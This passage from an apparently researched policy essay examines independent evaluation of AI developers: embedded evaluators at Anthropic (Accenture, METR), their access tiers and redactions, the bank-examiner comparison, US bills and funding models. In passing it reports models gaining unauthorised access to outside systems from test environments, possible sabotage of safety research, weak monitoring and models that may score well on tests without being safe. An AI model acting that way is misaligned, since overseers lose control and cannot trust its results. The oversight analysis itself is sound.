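| Accredited private auditors | Company usually chooses and pays, but a board can punish leniency | Depends on law or contract | Strong on records, uneven on AI models | Moderate | Over auditors only |
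| Licensed verification organisations | Company chooses from a licensed list | Can be a condition of certification | Can specialise | Moderate to high | Can refuse certification |
| Audits with graded assurance | Depends on who appoints the auditor | Deeper at each level | Scarce at the higher levels | Higher at each level | None without a separate law |
| Government inspectors | Independent of the company, exposed to politics | A legal right | Hard to recruit | High | Orders and fines |
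| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the company's consent | Close to an employee's | High, but few people have it | High | Publicity only |

These designs can be combined. For example, an oversight board could accredit embedded evaluators. A law could also remove these evaluators' main weakness by requiring a company to admit them.

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest with embedded evaluators. In a September 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company admit them, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei also wanted them to verify any promise to slow down AI development, because rivals can't otherwise tell whether a company has kept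 it.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Embedded evaluators should be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

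*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or the government. Neither kind of funding exists yet. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

This is hard to reconcile with the definition of independence in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later. By that definition, an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Anthropic's $1 billion averages $200 million a year, which would be only about 0.3% of that revenue even if Accenture received all of it. But the people running the account may depend on it far more than the firm does, which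 may also have been a problem at Arthur Andersen.

The October announcement was mainly about METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. The most detailed account of the terms is in Japanese, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

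Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information from the team, including customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of its models. It argues that evaluators also work with its competitors, and that leaking a model's design would be damaging, while the design is seldom relevant to risk. Staff can share design details if they prove relevant and the company approves. The six team members must also keep their work separate from the rest of METR.

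Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow investigation | What Anthropic decides the investigation needs | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Wider access | More information than in a narrow investigation | Its findings, without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
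| Employee-like access | Nearly everything its own risk team sees, including training and safeguards in operation | The same as with wider access |

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of the redaction categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified, which is a useful protection because readers will at least know that something is missing.

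METR does this work without payment from Anthropic. It described an evaluation in September as unpaid, and Anthropic has been discussing a trial of embedded evaluation that METR and other nonprofits would fund. METR can afford some of this work because it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

### What METR has been able to publish

METR published its recent reports under several different sets of terms. In the September evaluation, METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version.

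On 20 October METR published a more critical review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report that dealt with models acting against their developers' intentions. METR had agreed to the work before the October terms, so Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models had been low in mid-July, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because the safeguards worked. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

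The confidential version of the risk report gave examples of worrying behaviour by models and showed how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker, and sabotage of safety research more likely, than the public version suggested. This is good evidence that deeper access can change an evaluator's conclusions. METR recommended that four pieces of the withheld information be published and that people try to defeat the entire monitoring system to test it.

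In November Anthropic did use its right to redact, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, which is broader than the October categories, so this assessment doesn't show how the October terms will work.

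Readers have to take much of the November assessment on trust. METR found that a lot of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an outside expert can't tell whether METR chose the right one. Still, METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

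These reviews don't look performative in the sense of guaranteeing Anthropic a good result, but METR can't require the company to act on them. The October review, for instance, left Anthropic to decide whether to have anyone attack its monitoring system.

### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place in the largest banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners work inside it, where they can spot a danger to the public early. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Just Security, 2026), Aswad asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

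Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. He also says that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

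He was writing a month before Anthropic published the terms, which only partly address his objections. METR can now publish without permission, and the six evaluators work separately from METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Neither change gives METR any authority. The objection about social ties is harder to resolve. Few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know each other, so a strict rule could exclude most qualified candidates. It would be reasonable to bar evaluators from assessing close friends, partners or recent employers, and to accept looser professional ties if the evaluators disclose them.

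The comparison with banking is weakest on authority. A bank examiner works for a public body and has a legal right to see the bank's records, and the bank can't send the examiner away. Regulators can also order a bank to change what it does. Anthropic lets its evaluators in voluntarily. But METR can tell the public what it thinks, which is an advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are mostly confidential.

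Legal powers don't guarantee that a company will fix its faults, either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems. Even a public inspector therefore needs deadlines and a willingness to enforce them.

In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied having claimed to audit anything or to provide meaningful oversight. If readers now treat its reviews as a substitute for regulation, they are expecting more than METR promised, which is the "expectations gap" that Brundage and colleagues warned about.

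Embedded evaluators can also become a security risk. METR reported two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping model designs from an organisation that works with several AI companies.

### What other evaluators and companies have done

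Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In a pilot published in July, SecureBio reviewed the company's assessment of whether its models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It received the unredacted assessment and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk from known weapons was very small but not negligible, and that the risk from new ones was low but quite uncertain. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review.

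OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's September proposal by saying his company would do the same. OpenAI's earlier terms for the Hugging Face investigation had been much more restrictive, closer to Anthropic's narrowest tier than to METR's access.

AVERI, an organisation led by Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, was the outside auditor at Google DeepMind. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes him saying that AVERI took no compensation for the audit. Writing on AVERI's website, Carly Tryens urged policymakers to be ambitious in requiring deep and secure access. She thinks secure computing enclaves offer a middle way between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

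Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that access alone isn't enough. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), she thinks inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. An evaluator who tests only the model can also miss the effect of the software around it, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Two evaluators with the same access to a model could therefore reach different conclusions if only one tested the whole product.

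### Should the rules be flexible or fixed?

AI companies make a good argument that assessment should be flexible because the risks change faster than the rules. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed their own incidents. The accord now covers unintended access of this kind. A checklist drafted two years earlier might have required tests for bias and dangerous chemistry but not for whether a model could escape its test environment. An evaluator not bound by a checklist could have started asking about this after the first incident.

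Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, gives another reason not to fix the rules too early. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests, so an auditor could confirm a score and learn little about the danger.

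But she wants the evidence to be public, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgments that other people can't examine. This supports letting evaluators choose their methods but not letting companies hide what the evaluators find. Even if Anthropic had good commercial reasons for its redactions in November, they are a problem because other researchers can't improve a method when they can't see most of the evidence it produced.

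Flexibility is also least useful where people already know what to measure. Existing methods can calculate the invented bank's approval gap, so using six resident evaluators to do it would be wasteful. A fixed test by an accredited auditor would be enough, provided the law also required the bank to close the gap.

Companies can't choose, dismiss or outlast public inspectors as easily as they can auditors they hire, and inspectors can examine a company that would never volunteer. The European Commission's finding of breaches at X that the platform's paid auditor hadn't recorded offers some support for public inspection. But New York's weak enforcement of its hiring law shows that public enforcement can also be weak. Inspectors also depend on politicians. An administration whose president thinks AI firms should police themselves might leave inspectors without staff or tell them to stay away.

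American bills have taken quite different approaches:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would create a compulsory testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. Developers that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.
- The VET AI Act, first introduced by Senator John Hickenlooper in 2024, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators.
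- California's SB 813, in a 2025 version, would have the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain a legal defence against some injury claims.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill comes closest to public inspection, and its minimum daily fine is more than 600 times New York City's maximum for a single violation. The main difficulty would be finding enough staff who could understand what developers handed over. The VET AI Act would help with the gap Desai identified, but companies could ignore its guidelines. SB 813 would give developers a strong reason to seek certification. But under that bill, a careless certificate would do more harm than a careless audit, because it could make it harder for an injured person to win compensation.

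### Who should pay?

The simplest arrangement is for each company to pay its own auditor. The companies that create the risk then bear the cost, and no government has to collect or distribute the money. But an auditor may lose a client if it reports unwelcome findings. Strict supervision can reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it. In American financial auditing, companies pay a levy that helps fund the oversight board, but they still pay their own auditors directly.

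A pooled levy can break the link between a particular company and its auditor. Suppose five AI companies share a group of evaluators who cost $100 million a year, and each pays in proportion to its revenue:

company's levy = total cost × company's revenue ÷ combined revenue of all five

If the largest company has half of the combined revenue, it pays $50 million. An independent board assigns the evaluators, so none of them loses work by writing a harsh report about that company. But if the levy is voluntary, the company can threaten to leave and take half of the fund's income with it, which gives every evaluator a reason to avoid criticizing it. A voluntary levy could reduce this risk by requiring companies to give several years' notice before they stop paying, though a compulsory levy would be safer.

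Who controls the money matters as much as the levy, because a board of AI executives could still favour lenient evaluators. Gujarat's central pool was only one part of a larger reform, so it doesn't prove that pooling works by itself. Charging companies more when evaluators find faults would give them another reason to hide those faults. Basing the levy on revenue avoids this, but a company with little revenue could be training a very dangerous model and pay almost nothing. A minimum payment for anyone training a model above a certain size would help.

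Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding as a way to pay for audits on a larger scale. Anthropic was aiming to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The company knows more about the practical problems than most legislators do, but it would also be helping to set the terms under which evaluators examine it.

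Public money would allow evaluators to examine systems that matter to people who can't pay, such as the housing benefit software in the earlier example. It would also make taxpayers pay for checking some very rich companies, unless the government recovered the money through fees. If legislators set the budget each year, a company that couldn't influence an inspector might still persuade them to cut the inspector's funding. A levy that went directly to the inspecting agency would make that harder.

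Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent work so far because it can move quickly and doesn't require a new law. AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. This is a much smaller conflict of interest than a fee, though an evaluator who needed the free use would still risk losing it.

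Donations are probably too small and uncertain to support routine checks of every important system. METR's $71 million in commitments is a large sum for a nonprofit, but it is about a third of what Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation capacity in an average year. Donors also choose which dangers to address, and a fund for preventing AI catastrophes may not pay for checks on whether a bank treats women fairly. Some donors have financial ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety research, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Evaluators who rely on donations should therefore disclose their donors and any stakes those donors hold in the companies the evaluators examine.
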